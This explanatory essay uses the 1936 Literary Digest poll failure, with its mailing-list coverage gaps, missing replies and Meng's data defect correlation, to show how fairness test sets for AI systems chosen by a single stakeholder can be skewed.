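# The 1936 Literary Digest poll and fairness test sets chosen by a single stakeholder

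## What did the Literary Digest do in 1936, and what does it have to do with testing AI?

The Literary Digest was an American weekly magazine that ran large postal polls before presidential elections. In the autumn of 1936 it mailed about ten million postcard ballots, got almost 2.4 million back, and reported a clear lead for the Republican challenger, Governor Alf Landon of Kansas. Days later the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt, won re-election by a landslide. Statistics teachers have since used the poll as the standard example of a huge sample that produced the wrong result.

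The poll bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because people who test an AI system also work from a sample. The cases used to test whether a system treats different groups of people equally well are often chosen by a single party, such as the company that built the system or a group campaigning against it. The Digest's 1936 sample lost voters at two points, because some never received a ballot and most of those who did never returned it. Cases can go missing from an AI test in similar ways.

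### The poll

In *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, Chance, Kerr and Palmer trace the Digest's presidential polls to 1916, when the magazine surveyed Illinois, Indiana, New Jersey, New York and Ohio. It added California in 1920 and went nationwide in 1924. In its 1924 advertisement *Who Will Be President?*, the magazine promised ballots to fifteen million voters "of all classes and occupations", more than half the number who had voted in 1920. The news magazine Time put the 1928 mailing at about 19.6 million names and noted that the mailings also solicited subscriptions.

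The Digest correctly predicted the winner of all five presidential elections from 1916 to 1932, though its vote shares were less accurate than that record suggests. In 1932 James Farley, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, said that no sane person could escape the implication of so gigantic a sample. The Digest was still reprinting his remark in 1936.

The magazine compiled a list of about ten million names for its 1936 poll. Runestone Academy's *Investigation 1.16*, a statistics teaching text, calls the poll the most extensive opinion poll in history to that date, but the Digest's mailings of 1924 and 1928 were bigger. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, lists the sources of the addresses: rosters of clubs and associations, voter registration rolls, occupational records, and mail-order and city directories. Most came from telephone directories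 and registers of car owners. Some textbooks add the magazine's subscribers, but the Digest did not use its subscription list. Staff addressed the cards by hand, more than 250,000 a day. Each card asked how the recipient meant to vote in November and how they had voted in 1932.

The first batch of ballots, from Maine, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, gave Landon 16,056 votes and Roosevelt 7,645. Time reported that political observers discounted the lead because the ballots were few, none came from a big city, and three of the four states usually voted Republican. The Digest's 1932 poll had also opened with the Republican ahead, and Roosevelt had gone on to win. This time Landon's lead narrowed as more ballots arrived but did not disappear.

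The Literary Digest published its final count on 31 October in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936). The editors described the figures as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". They made "no claim to infallibility", but a few paragraphs later they called theirs a poll "that has always previously been correct". In 1932 they had overruled their own figures for Rhode Island and Massachusetts because they believed too few Democrats there had returned ballots, and the election had proved them right. In 1936 they again doubted their figures for those two states, thinking Landon's share too high, but they still listed both states for him.

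Each American state has a number of electoral votes, which normally all go to the candidate who wins the state. Time took the Digest's figures to mean that Landon would win 32 states and 370 electoral votes, and Roosevelt 16 states and 161. In the election on 3 November, Landon won eight electoral votes. Roosevelt took 60.8 percent of the popular vote to Landon's 36.5 percent.

Chance and colleagues recovered the state tables from the original issues and found that the poll had overstated the Republican share in every state, by more than 30 percentage points in Rhode Island and Massachusetts. (They also found copying errors in a widely used online version of the 1936 table, on the teaching site History Matters. For example, it gives California the same Roosevelt count as Arkansas.) The Digest went out of business within about two years of the poll.

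### Why two sets of percentages circulate

Later writers report the Digest's figure for Landon as either 54 or 57 percent. Both figures come from the same cards. The magazine's headline gave counts, which writers have divided by two different totals.

The Digest received 2,376,523 replies. Landon had 1,293,669 of them (54.4 percent) and Roosevelt had 972,897 (40.9 percent), which round to the familiar 54 to 41. The remaining 110,000 or so included replies for William Lemke of the Union Party. Among the 2,266,566 replies for the two main candidates, Landon had 57.1 percent and Roosevelt had 42.9 percent. In the election, Roosevelt won 60.8 percent of all votes, or 62.5 percent of the two-party vote.

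| | Landon | Roosevelt |
|---|---|---|
| Digest, share of all replies | 54.4% | 40.9% |
| Election, share of all votes | 36.5% | 60.8% |
| Digest, two-party share | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Election, two-party share | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The poll and the election can be compared by shares of the total vote or of the two-party vote, as long as both use the same measure. As a share of the total vote, the Digest put Landon 17.9 points too high and Roosevelt 19.9 points too low. As a share of the two-party vote, it put Landon 19.6 points too high and Roosevelt 19.6 points too low. Comparing Landon's 57 percent of the two-party vote in the poll with his 36.5 percent of the total vote in the election makes the error look larger than it was.

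### What George Gallup predicted

George Gallup, a market researcher with a doctorate in applied psychology, founded the American Institute of Public Opinion in 1935. In 1936 he made two forecasts, one about the Digest's poll and one about the election, and popular accounts tend to embellish both.

Time's *The Black & White Beans*, a later profile of Gallup, gives the usual version of the story, in which he announced that the Digest's methods were bound to give Landon 56 percent. Teaching accounts add that he worked this out from only 3,000 people. Lusinchi objects, in comments reprinted in HuffPost's *Dr. George Gallup and the Literary Digest Poll*, that Gallup's newspaper column of 12 July 1936 was conditional. Gallup wrote that if the Digest were polling "at the present time" by its usual procedure, Landon "would be shown in the lead". Lusinchi reads this as a remark about July that became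 a prediction of the final result only after the Digest had failed. Another member of the American pollsters' association disputed Lusinchi's account at length. Even on Lusinchi's reading, Gallup had said in print, weeks before the Digest reported any returns, that its procedure favoured Landon.

Gallup's forecast of the election itself had the right winner. Just before the vote he gave Roosevelt 40 states and 477 electoral votes. *The Gallup scorecard*, in The Christian Science Monitor, lists his final popular-vote figures as 55.7 percent for Roosevelt and 44.3 percent for Landon, beside the official 60.8 and 36.5. Gallup's two figures add up to 100, so they are two-party shares, and the right comparison for Roosevelt is 62.5 percent, his share of the two-party vote. Using the official 60.8 would understate Gallup's error at about five points. Lusinchi calculates that Gallup was 6.8 points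 too low, roughly a third of the Digest's error and in the same direction.

Many retellings also get Gallup's method wrong. He filled quotas, but a course page from DePaul University states that he used simple random sampling, in which every person in the country is equally likely to be chosen. Chance and colleagues likewise connect his success with random sampling. According to *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006), a history of the early polling business, interviewers received written instructions to reach a certain number of people of given incomes, sexes and ages, but no names. They had to find these people themselves, and since asking about income seemed rude, they judged it from the neighbourhood, the house, or possessions such as a refrigerator. In 1936 Gallup combined these interviews with postal ballots of his own.

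Neither poll was random. Gallup's advantage was that he tried to match his sample to the voters on known characteristics such as state, age and party preference, while the Digest counted whatever ballots came back. His sample was also far smaller than the Digest's. DePaul's page gives 50,000 people, but a 1937 article that Lusinchi cites gives 125,000. Gallup's quotas did not remove all the error, and he later admitted that he, too, had reached too few people on low incomes.

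### The terms, with the poll as the example

Survey researchers have names for each stage at which a poll like this one can go wrong, and the same names apply to AI tests.

The *target population* is every person or case that a result is meant to describe. For the Digest, it was the about 45.6 million people who would vote in November 1936. The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the sample is drawn. The Digest's frame was the telephone books, car registers, club rosters and other lists from which it took addresses.

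A *coverage gap* is the part of the target population that is not in the frame and so cannot be selected. A voter with no telephone, no car and no entry in the other lists could not receive a ballot, however many the Digest mailed. The size of this group is uncertain. Lusinchi estimates that 37 percent of voters had neither a car nor a telephone, but some of them received ballots through the other lists, so the gap must have been smaller. The gap could cause an error only if voters outside the lists split between the candidates differently from voters on them.

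The *response rate* is the share of the people approached who reply. The Digest's was about 24 percent, up from 15 percent in 1932. *Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises because people who reply differ from those who don't on the thing being measured. A low response rate doesn't by itself cause this bias, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose a list holds 500 Landon supporters and 500 Roosevelt supporters. If 100 from each side reply, the response rate is 20 percent, and the replies split evenly, as the list does. If 150 Landon supporters and 100 Roosevelt supporters reply, the response rate rises to 25 percent, but Landon appears to lead 60 to 40 on a list that is evenly split. The Digest's editors had described this problem in 1932, when they wrote about Democratic ballots that failed to come back.

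The first of the two faults arises when somebody compiles the list, and the second after the cards have gone out. Historians of polling still disagree about which one distorted the 1936 results more.

### From ballots to test cases

A *test set* is the collection of examples on which an AI system's performance is measured. Suppose a bank uses a system that scores loan applications by predicting who will repay. To check whether it treats men and women alike, its developer picks 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the bank's records, all of whom repaid their loans. The system marks 80 of the men and 110 of the women as likely to default. Since they all repaid, these predictions are wrong, and the error rate is 8 percent for men and 11 percent for women. The *fairness gap* is the difference in a system's error rate, or some other outcome, between two groups of people. Here it is three percentage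 points.

A *stakeholder* is a party with an interest in how the system behaves. The developer, the bank, the regulator, an advocacy group for borrowers, and the applicants whom the system scores are all stakeholders. A *stakeholder test set* is a set of test examples that one stakeholder alone has chosen.

The bank presumably wants the three-point figure to describe everyone who applies for a loan. But the developer's sampling frame was the record of past borrowers, which leaves out applicants who were turned down and so never had a loan to repay. An advocacy group might build a different test set by inviting people to send in refusals they thought unjust. That set would include some of the applicants missing from the bank's records, but only those who saw the invitation and answered it. The two test sets could give very different fairness gaps for the same system.

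Within days of the election, the Digest's readers could see from the official vote count that the poll was wrong and by how much. Nobody has a similar count of the mistakes a lending system makes across all its applicants, because those who are refused get no chance to show that they would have repaid. A test set can therefore stay in use for a long time without anyone noticing that it is skewed.

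The 1936 poll missed some people because they weren't on its list and others because they didn't reply. A fairness test may have the same two faults when a single stakeholder chooses its examples. If it does, we need to know which conclusions the test can still support, and whether anyone can repair it afterward or has to choose the examples differently from the start.

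## Was it the mailing list or the missing replies that sank the poll?

Most textbook writers blame the Digest's mailing list. Since 1976 several researchers have put more of the blame on the ballots that never came back. The difference matters because a better list would not have persuaded more of Roosevelt's supporters to return their ballots. The only national data that can separate the two causes come from a survey Gallup's institute ran in May 1937, six months after the election. The survey has serious flaws, and the researchers who used it disagree considerably about how much of the Digest's error each cause explains.

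### The textbook explanation

The usual explanation for the poll's failure is the Digest's reliance on telephone directories and car registers. In the Depression, people who could afford a telephone or a car were better off than average, and better-off people tended to vote Republican. On this account, the magazine polled a prosperous, Republican part of the electorate and took it to represent all voters.

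Commentators blamed the mailing list within days of the election. In November 1936, The New Republic's column *The Week* called the election a class contest and said the Digest had sent too many of its ballots to the well-to-do, "with no intention to deceive". It added that Gallup's method had been "triumphantly vindicated".

Gallup and his two main competitors, Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper, promoted the same explanation for years. Lusinchi traces how it became simpler as they and their colleagues repeated it. In 1938 Gallup blamed an "income bias" in the sample. In a 1940 book he mentioned other causes but treated them as minor. By 1972 he was writing that the lists of car and telephone owners explained the failure "rather simply".

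All three men had a commercial interest in blaming the list. They sold a new kind of poll, whose main selling point was a more careful choice of whom to ask, and more than sixty newspapers were buying Gallup's results by 1937. Crossley called the Digest's method "outmoded" that year. The Digest's failure also threatened them, since clients might conclude that no poll could be trusted. Time's *The Press* recalled in 1940 that the failure had left most of the newer pollsters "trembling in their boots". If the list was to blame, the new pollsters already had the remedy. Blaming missing replies would have been more awkward, particularly for Gallup, who had used postal ballots himself in 1936. Their interest is a reason to check the mailing-list explanation against evidence, though it doesn't make that explanation false.

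Lusinchi found that Darrell Huff's popular 1954 book on the misuse of statistics and dozens of later works blamed the poll's failure on a mailing list skewed toward wealthy voters. One 1983 handbook of survey research even says the Digest mailed ballots to every telephone subscriber in the United States. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* also starts with the wealthy voters, then turns to a second source of bias that is "less well discussed in academic circles".

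Similar lists had picked the winner in 1924, 1928 and 1932, so anyone who blames the list must explain what changed in 1936. The usual answer is that income had not divided voters so sharply before. Koudryavtseva, in *The Poll That Changed Polling*, argues that by 1932 the slump had turned rich and poor alike against President Herbert Hoover, while in 1936 Roosevelt's tax plans set well-off voters against him. The earlier polls fit this answer only in part. Chance and colleagues calculated that the Digest overstated the Republican share in the average state by 4.9 percentage points in 1924, 7.3 in 1928, 0.3 in 1932 and 17.4 in 1936. The poll therefore leaned Republican before Roosevelt was president, but it still picked the right winner in 1924 and 1928 because Republicans won both elections. These figures can't show whether the lean came from the list or from the replies.

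### Bryson's objection and the 1937 survey

The statistician Maurice Bryson challenged the textbook explanation in a short 1976 article, *The Literary Digest Poll: Making of a Statistical Myth*. He found it implausible that the mailing list could have caused so large an error. He argued that the low response rate pointed to voluntary response, meaning that the people who chose to reply differed from those who didn't. In Koudryavtseva's summary, he also held that cars and telephones were so common by 1936 that the Digest's lists should have produced a correct forecast.

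Bryson had a point about cars, which about 57 percent of American households had, though only 33 percent had a telephone. But he offered no data on how the people on the list had voted, so his explanation was as much a conjecture as the one he attacked.

The data had existed for almost forty years. Don Cahalan, a master's student in psychology at the University of Iowa, had persuaded Gallup's institute to add questions about the Digest to one of its regular surveys. Between 19 and 24 May 1937, interviewers asked people whether they had received a Digest ballot, whether they had returned it, and whether they had changed their minds between returning it and the election. They also asked how people had voted in November and recorded who had a car or a telephone. Of the 2,285 voters in the survey, 764 said they had received a ballot and had backed one of the two main candidates.

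The sample was poor by modern standards. It was another of Gallup's quota samples, so each voter's chance of being included is unknown. Telephone owners were overrepresented, at 52 percent of the sample against 33 percent of households. Of the voters interviewed, 65.8 percent said they had chosen Roosevelt, who actually won 60.8 percent. The answers also depended on memory. The political scientist Peverill Squire, who analysed the survey in 1988, suspected that some Landon voters had claimed afterward to have backed the winner. Lusinchi thinks it more likely that the interviewers met too many of Roosevelt's supporters.

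Of the 764 people who had received a Digest ballot, 487 (64 percent) said they had returned it, but the Digest's actual response rate was 24 percent. Either people who had replied were heavily overrepresented among those interviewed, or many people wrongly said they had replied. Estimates of how much the mailing list contributed to the poll's error depend largely on which of these happened.

Cahalan also ran his own survey in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, between December 1936 and February 1937. He had more than 10,000 names that the Digest had taken from the local telephone book. He drew a systematic random sample of 693 by taking names at a fixed interval, and interviewed 80 percent of them by telephone. His sample was much better than Gallup's, though it covered only one city.

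The people he reached split 47 percent for Roosevelt and 53 percent for Landon, in a city where the two candidates had tied. With about 550 interviews, the margin of error is roughly four points either way, so the telephone list may have had no political lean, or it may have leaned several points toward Landon. The difference in replies was much clearer, with Landon's supporters twice as likely as Roosevelt's to say they had returned their ballots.

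Cahalan and his thesis director, Norman Meier, published both surveys in 1939. They called the faults of the list "minor" compared with the factors that affected who returned a ballot. They had figures on how car and telephone owners had voted but did not report them. Hardly anyone cited the article. Squire, who worked at the same university half a century later, believed he was the first to use the Gallup survey. The year after Squire's article appeared, Cahalan wrote to the journal to point out that he had reached the same conclusions in 1938.

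### How people with cars and telephones voted

In the uncorrected survey, Roosevelt led even among people who had both a car and a telephone. That lead is hard to trust because the sample contained too many Roosevelt voters. Lusinchi therefore weighted the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matched known totals.

Lusinchi used a method called raking, which starts with a table that divides voters by candidate and by car and telephone ownership. The analyst scales the figures for each candidate so that the totals match the election result. This changes the totals for car and telephone ownership, so the analyst scales those to match the known ownership figures, then repeats both steps until both sets of totals fit. Lusinchi had ownership figures only for households in general, so he had to assume that they held for voters too.

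| What voters owned | Estimated share of voters | Roosevelt, uncorrected | Roosevelt, weighted | Landon, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and telephone | 27.3% | 54.9% | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Car only | 29.7% | 67.6% | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Telephone only | 5.8% | 69.5% | 61.9% | 37.4% |
| Neither | 37.2% | 79.1% | 72.5% | 24.6% |

After weighting, Landon led only among people who had both a car and a telephone, and that lead was small enough to be due to chance. Roosevelt had 53.9 percent of the vote among everyone with a car, a telephone or both, which contradicts the textbook explanation's assumption that these people preferred Landon.

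The sampling frame was partly to blame, although Lusinchi concludes that it "was not to blame". Car and telephone owners gave Roosevelt about seven points less than the electorate as a whole did, so a poll of owners alone would have named the right winner but understated his vote. The Digest's list also seems to have leaned toward people with both a car and a telephone, who were the most Republican group. By Lusinchi's count, they made up about 62 percent of the people who received a ballot, compared with an estimated 27 percent of all voters. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, since Gallup's interviewers met too many such people, but some gap is expected because the same household could appear in both the telephone book and the car register.

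The survey also covered people who received no ballot. Koudryavtseva, citing Squire's article, reports that 71 percent of Roosevelt's voters and 27 percent of Landon's did not get one, and concludes that the list was the main cause of the failure. But these numbers are almost certainly the candidates' shares of the vote among people who got no ballot. They add up to 98 percent, as shares within a single group would, and subtracting the ballot recipients in Lusinchi's tables from the survey's totals leaves about 1,500 voters, of whom 71 percent chose Roosevelt and 27 percent Landon. Among those who did get a ballot, Roosevelt had about 55 percent. This is still good evidence of a fault in the list, because the voters it missed favoured Roosevelt much more than the voters it reached.

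### Who sent the ballots back

Lusinchi knew from the Digest's count that Roosevelt had 42.9 percent of the two-party vote among the cards that came back. For the people who did not reply, he had to rely on the Gallup survey, and after correcting it he estimated Roosevelt's share at 60.9 percent.

If the Digest had sent out 1,000 ballots in these proportions, about 566 would have gone to Roosevelt's supporters and 434 to Landon's. About 102 of Roosevelt's supporters (18 percent) and 136 of Landon's (31 percent) would have replied. Roosevelt would have had 132 more supporters than Landon on the mailing list but 34 fewer among the replies.

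Landon's supporters were more likely to reply than Roosevelt's even when Lusinchi compares people in similar circumstances. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because prosperous, educated people answer more letters and also vote Republican, which was Gallup's explanation when he discussed the missing replies at all. Among those with both a car and a telephone, 34.5 percent of Landon's supporters replied, against 16.9 percent of Roosevelt's. Among those with neither, the figures were 40.5 and 24.5 percent, although this group had only 77 people and the difference could be chance. Landon's supporters also replied at a higher rate in every occupation Lusinchi examined. The exception was the youngest voters, aged 21 to 24, but the survey had only 34 of them.

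Lusinchi's own explanation is that Landon's supporters were angry about the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic relief and reform, and the card gave them a chance to say so before the election. The rise in the response rate since 1932 fits this explanation. So does the fact that people who replied in 1936 remembered giving Roosevelt 48 percent of their votes in 1932, when he had won 57 percent of the vote. The remembered votes are weaker evidence, since a mailing list with too many Republicans on it would have produced the same result.

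### Two ways of dividing the error

The Digest's error in Roosevelt's share came partly from the difference between the electorate and the people on its mailing list, and partly from the difference between the people on the list and those who replied. To separate the two exactly, we would need Roosevelt's true share among everyone on the list, which nobody knows.

Squire made what he called a "rough calculation" and attributed 11 points to the mailing list and 7 to nonresponse. These numbers match the gaps between groups in the uncorrected survey, where Roosevelt had 66 percent among all voters interviewed, 55 percent among those who had received a ballot, and 48 percent among those who said they had returned it.

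Lusinchi objects that the middle figure is wrong. In the survey, people who said they had replied made up 64 percent of those who had received a ballot, when they should have been 24 percent. This group favoured Landon, so counting too many of them makes the whole list look more Republican than it was. Changing the response rate to 24 percent while keeping the survey's votes as they are raises Roosevelt's share of the list from 54.8 percent to 61.9 percent.

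Lusinchi then corrected the votes as well. His figure for Roosevelt's share of the list was 56.6 percent, which gives this division:

- error from the list: 62.5 − 56.6 = 5.9 points
- error from the missing replies: 56.6 − 42.9 = 13.7 points

This reverses Squire's order, but it rests on an assumption about people who did not reply. Among respondents, the survey gave Roosevelt 48.5 percent and the Digest's count gave him 42.9, so the survey overstated his support. There was no such count for nonrespondents, who gave Roosevelt 66.1 percent in the survey. Lusinchi assumed that this figure was too high in the same proportion. He multiplied Roosevelt's 66.1 by 42.9/48.5, which gives 58.5, and Landon's 33.9 by 57.1/51.5, which gives 37.6. Roosevelt's share of their sum is 60.9 percent.

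He calls this a compromise "in the absence of better information". Without the compromise, Roosevelt's share stays at 66.1 percent among the nonrespondents and becomes 60.6 percent across the whole list. The list then accounts for only 1.9 points of the error and the missing replies for 17.7.

Lusinchi attributes the 64 percent to a sampling fault, in which the interviewers met too many people who had replied. The result moves the other way if they instead met a fair selection of the people who had received ballots, and many of those people wrongly said they had returned them. In that case, the answers would not reliably separate people who replied from people who didn't, and the best guide to the list would be the votes of all 764 recipients, of whom 54.8 percent backed Roosevelt. The survey as a whole overstated his two-party share by about four points, so subtracting those leaves him with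 about 51 percent of the list. Roughly 12 points of the error would then come from the list and 8 from the missing replies, which is close to Squire's answer.

| How one treats the survey | Roosevelt's share of the list | Error from the list | Error from missing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squire's rough calculation | 55% | 11 | 7 |
| Lusinchi's weighting | 56.6% | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| Lusinchi's response rate, nonrespondents uncorrected | 60.6% | 1.9 | 17.7 |
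| Excess returns are all false claims | about 51% | about 12 | about 8 |

The Cedar Rapids survey gives some reason to suspect that people falsely claimed to have returned their ballots. Cahalan drew his names at random from the Digest's own list, so the share of repliers among the people he interviewed should not have been much higher than their share of the list. Yet 59 percent of the people he interviewed said they had returned their ballots. If the city's true response rate had been 24 percent, the same as the country's, and every replier he approached had agreed to be interviewed, repliers would still have made up only 30 percent of his interviews. Cedar Rapids may have had an unusually high response rate, but it would have needed to be about twice the national rate to remove the discrepancy.

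Lusinchi estimates Roosevelt's support on the mailing list at between 53.1 and 60.1 percent. That range accounts for chance in picking the 764 people but not for the possibility that they misreported what they did with their ballots, which could matter more.

### Chicago, Scranton and Allentown

Better evidence comes from the Digest's issue of 14 November 1936, in which the editors tried to work out what had gone wrong. They rejected the charge that they had missed poorer voters, and cited three cities where they had not depended on telephone books or car registers. They had mailed ballots to every third registered voter in Chicago, every second in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and all of them in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Landon still led in all three cities' polls, much as he had in the national poll.

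The editors defended their mailing list by pointing out that every registered voter in Allentown was sent a ballot, whether or not he had a telephone. This was a good defence of the list, because the poll still favoured Landon there even though the list left out almost no voters. The most likely cause is that Landon's supporters were more willing to reply.

The Digest's editors came close to blaming the missing replies. They asked why only one in five of the Chicago voters had replied, why most of those were Republicans, and whether Republicans lived nearer to mailboxes. They had suspected the same thing in 1932. But they did not apply this idea to the national result, and they ended with no explanation for the failure.

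The results from the three cities also help to choose between the competing estimates of how much error came from the mailing list and how much from missing replies. If missing replies had lowered Roosevelt's share by only about 8 points, a poll of all registered voters would normally have shown him winning. Nationally, subtracting 8 points from his 62.5 percent leaves more than 54. For Landon to lead such a poll, either Roosevelt was much weaker in that city than in the country, or missing replies lowered his share by much more than 8 points. It would be surprising if Roosevelt had been that weak in all three cities. The results therefore support Lusinchi's view that missing replies caused more of the error, but they don't confirm his exact figures. They come from only three places, and the people who replied to a poll there may not have behaved like those elsewhere.

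### What remains uncertain

The mailing list and the missing replies both pushed the forecast toward Landon. People who received no ballot favoured Roosevelt more than those who received one, and Landon's supporters were more likely to return theirs. If everyone on the list had replied, the Digest would very probably have named the right winner. Squire and Lusinchi agree on this, although they disagree about almost everything else in the calculation. Roosevelt's lead among people on the list could have been comfortable or, if many people misreported returning their ballots, very thin.

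Most later writers who have looked at the data give more weight to the missing replies. Philippou (2021), in *Why Do Polls Fail?*, lists the unrepresentative mailing list first and the unrepresentative replies as "second and more important". That judgment is reasonable, and the three cities are the best evidence for it. But nobody can say with confidence that the list lowered Roosevelt's share in the poll by 6 points rather than 2 or 12, because the estimate depends on how people who threw away a postcard in autumn 1936 described it to an interviewer the following May.

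A random sample of the ten million names on the mailing list, taken soon after the election, could have settled most of this question. Cahalan took one in Cedar Rapids, but nobody took one nationwide.

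## Why did two million replies give a confident wrong answer?

Almost every random sample is a little off by chance. Suppose an election is exactly tied and a pollster draws 1,000 voters at random. About 95 times in 100, her result will be within three percentage points of the true split. With 4,000 voters, it will be within about a point and a half, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Newspapers print this range beside a poll as its *margin of error*.

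The margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people in it. Roosevelt had 42.9 percent of the Digest's 2,266,566 two-party replies, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.429 × 0.571 / 2,266,566) = 0.00064, or about 0.06 of a percentage point. The poll's actual error was about 300 times as large.

The formula failed because it assumes every voter was equally likely to end up in the sample. *Selection error* arises when people who would give one answer are more likely to end up in the sample than people who would give another. A bigger sample gathered in the same way has the same error. If the Digest had mailed twenty million ballots to the same kinds of people, and twice as many had replied in the same proportions, Roosevelt would still have had 42.9 percent, but the margin of error would have fallen to less than 0.05 points.

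### Two formulas for the missing people

Selection error can come from the sampling frame or from the replies, and a short formula gives the size of each part.

Let u be the share of the target population outside the frame. Let C be the average answer among people in the frame, and U the average among people outside it. The true average for everyone is (1 − u) × C + u × U. A survey that got an answer from everyone in the frame would report C. Subtracting the true average from C leaves:

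coverage error = u × (C − U)

Coverage error is the share of voters a poll leaves out times the difference in Roosevelt support between the voters it covers and those it leaves out. In the weighted estimates from the 1937 survey, about 37.2 percent of voters had neither a car nor a telephone, and 72.5 percent of them chose Roosevelt, compared with 53.9 percent of everyone else. A poll that reached every car and telephone owner and nobody else would have had an error of 0.372 × (53.9 − 72.5) = −6.9 points.

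The second formula works the same way inside the frame. Let m be the share of people in the frame who don't reply, R the average answer among those who do, and M the average among those who don't. Then:

nonresponse error = m × (R − M)

About 76.2 percent of the people who received a Digest ballot did not return it. Roosevelt had 42.9 percent of the two-party vote among the replies and, on the corrected estimate from the 1937 survey, 60.9 percent among the nonrespondents. The error is 0.762 × (42.9 − 60.9) = −13.7 points, which matches the earlier figure for the missing replies. (The match confirms the arithmetic but not the survey, since both calculations use the same estimate.)

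Neither formula contains the number of replies. Each error is a share multiplied by a difference, so it disappears if either one is zero.

For the same reason, a survey's response rate alone tells us little about how wrong the survey is. The National Research Council, in *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. It also describes a test in which the Pew Research Center ran a survey by its usual method, with a 25 percent response rate, and again with more effort, reaching 50 percent. The two versions were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points on the other seven. The Digest's response rate rose between 1932 and 1936, but its forecast became much worse.

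In 1936 the coverage and nonresponse errors both favoured Landon, but the two can also offset each other. Peytchev, Carley-Baxter and Black (2008), in *Multiple Sources of Nonobservation Error in Telephone Surveys*, studied an American survey on partner and sexual violence that had called only landlines. They went back to a sample of the people who had not responded, and separately called adults who had only a mobile phone. The two errors ran in opposite directions before weighting, but in the same direction after it, so they added up. The evidence is thin, because only 6.4 percent of the earlier nonrespondents took part and the mobile sample produced just 132 interviews. But it also follows from the formulas that the errors can offset each other. If a list makes a result six points too low and missing replies make it six points too high, the result is right by accident, and fixing only the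 list will leave it six points too high.

### One equation for both faults

The two formulas require figures for people who were never in the sample, and survey researchers rarely have them. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to express the whole error at once. The identity in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much answers vary across the population. For a question with two possible answers, it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share giving one of them. Meng calls ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and giving that answer, the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if people with that answer are more likely to be in the sample, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two are unrelated.

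The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however it was collected. It does require that the recorded answers are true. Some of the Digest's respondents may have changed their minds after mailing the card, or not voted, and the correlation below includes the effect of those errors too.

To apply it to the Digest we need the number of voters. Past Daily's *November 6, 1936* gives about 27.75 million votes for Roosevelt and 16.68 million for Landon, or 44.43 million together. The steps are:

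- sampled share: f = 2,266,566 / 44,430,000 = 0.0510
- quantity term: √((1 − f)/f) = √(0.9490 / 0.0510) = 4.31
- standard deviation: σ = √(0.6246 × 0.3754) = 0.484
- error in Roosevelt's share: 0.4292 − 0.6246 = −0.195
- correlation: ρ = −0.195 / (4.31 × 0.484) = −0.094

(The error is 19.5 points here and 19.6 elsewhere only because the earlier figure comes from shares already rounded to one decimal place.)

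The Digest's replies included about 3.5 percent of Roosevelt's voters and 7.8 percent of Landon's, so a Landon voter was 2.2 times as likely to be counted. Yet the correlation between voting for Roosevelt and being in the sample was only −0.09, which most researchers would call weak. More than nine in ten voters on both sides were absent, so knowing how somebody voted hardly helps predict whether they were in the sample. The forecast, however, depended entirely on the few voters who were in it.

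Meng converts the error into an *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the sample in hand. A random sample of k people has an average squared error of about σ²/k. Setting this equal to the Digest's squared error and solving for k gives:

k = σ² / error² = 0.2345 / 0.0382 = 6.1

Meng's own formula, f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), gives the same number. By this measure, the Digest's 2.27 million replies were worth about six voters drawn at random. The comparison is based on the typical size of the error, and in one respect it makes the Digest poll look better than it was. A random sample of six voters could have erred toward either candidate, and would have shown a Landon lead only about one time in seven.

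The result also explains why doubling the mailing would not have helped. With twice as many replies in the same proportions, f would double to 0.102, but the correlation would strengthen from −0.094 to −0.136. The error would be unchanged, and the effective sample size would still be about six.

Much smaller correlations can also make a large sample unreliable. Meng considered a pool of all the polls taken before the 2016 presidential election, which he guessed might cover 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people, close to the size of the Digest's sample. From a large academic election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, roughly a nineteenth of the Digest's. That correlation cut the effective sample size to about 400 and put the margin of error at about 5 points, when the usual formula would give 0.06 points. In another of his examples,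 a sample contains half of all eligible voters, about 115 million people, and a correlation of 0.05 cuts the effective sample size to 400.

The size of the population matters here, although statistics courses usually teach that it doesn't. The ratio of the actual error to the random error expected from a sample of that size is ρ × √(N − 1), where N is the population size. This ratio is about 620 for the Digest poll, but the same correlation would give about 9 in a town of 10,000 voters. Random sampling avoids the problem because it makes the correlation shrink as the population grows, which doesn't happen when a poll collects whatever answers come back.

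Meng warns that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A larger sample narrows the margin of error around an estimate that selection has already biased, so the true value becomes less likely to fall within that margin.

### Why the Digest's record misled its editors

The editors relied on their record as well as the poll's size. Shortly before the 1936 election, a young man in Massachusetts challenged them to bet 100,000 dollars on their figures. The Literary Digest wrote in its printed reply, "So far, we have been right in every Poll," which was true if being right meant naming the winner.

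The table gives the average state errors that Chance and colleagues calculated. It also shows how closely each poll's pattern of errors resembled the previous poll's.

| Election | Winner | Average overstatement of the Republican share | Correlation with the previous poll's state errors | Named the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Coolidge (Republican) | 4.9 points | – | Yes |
| 1928 | Hoover (Republican) | 7.3 points | 0.67 | Yes |
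| 1932 | Roosevelt (Democrat) | 0.3 points | 0.72 | Yes |
| 1936 | Roosevelt (Democrat) | 17.4 points | 0.30 | No |

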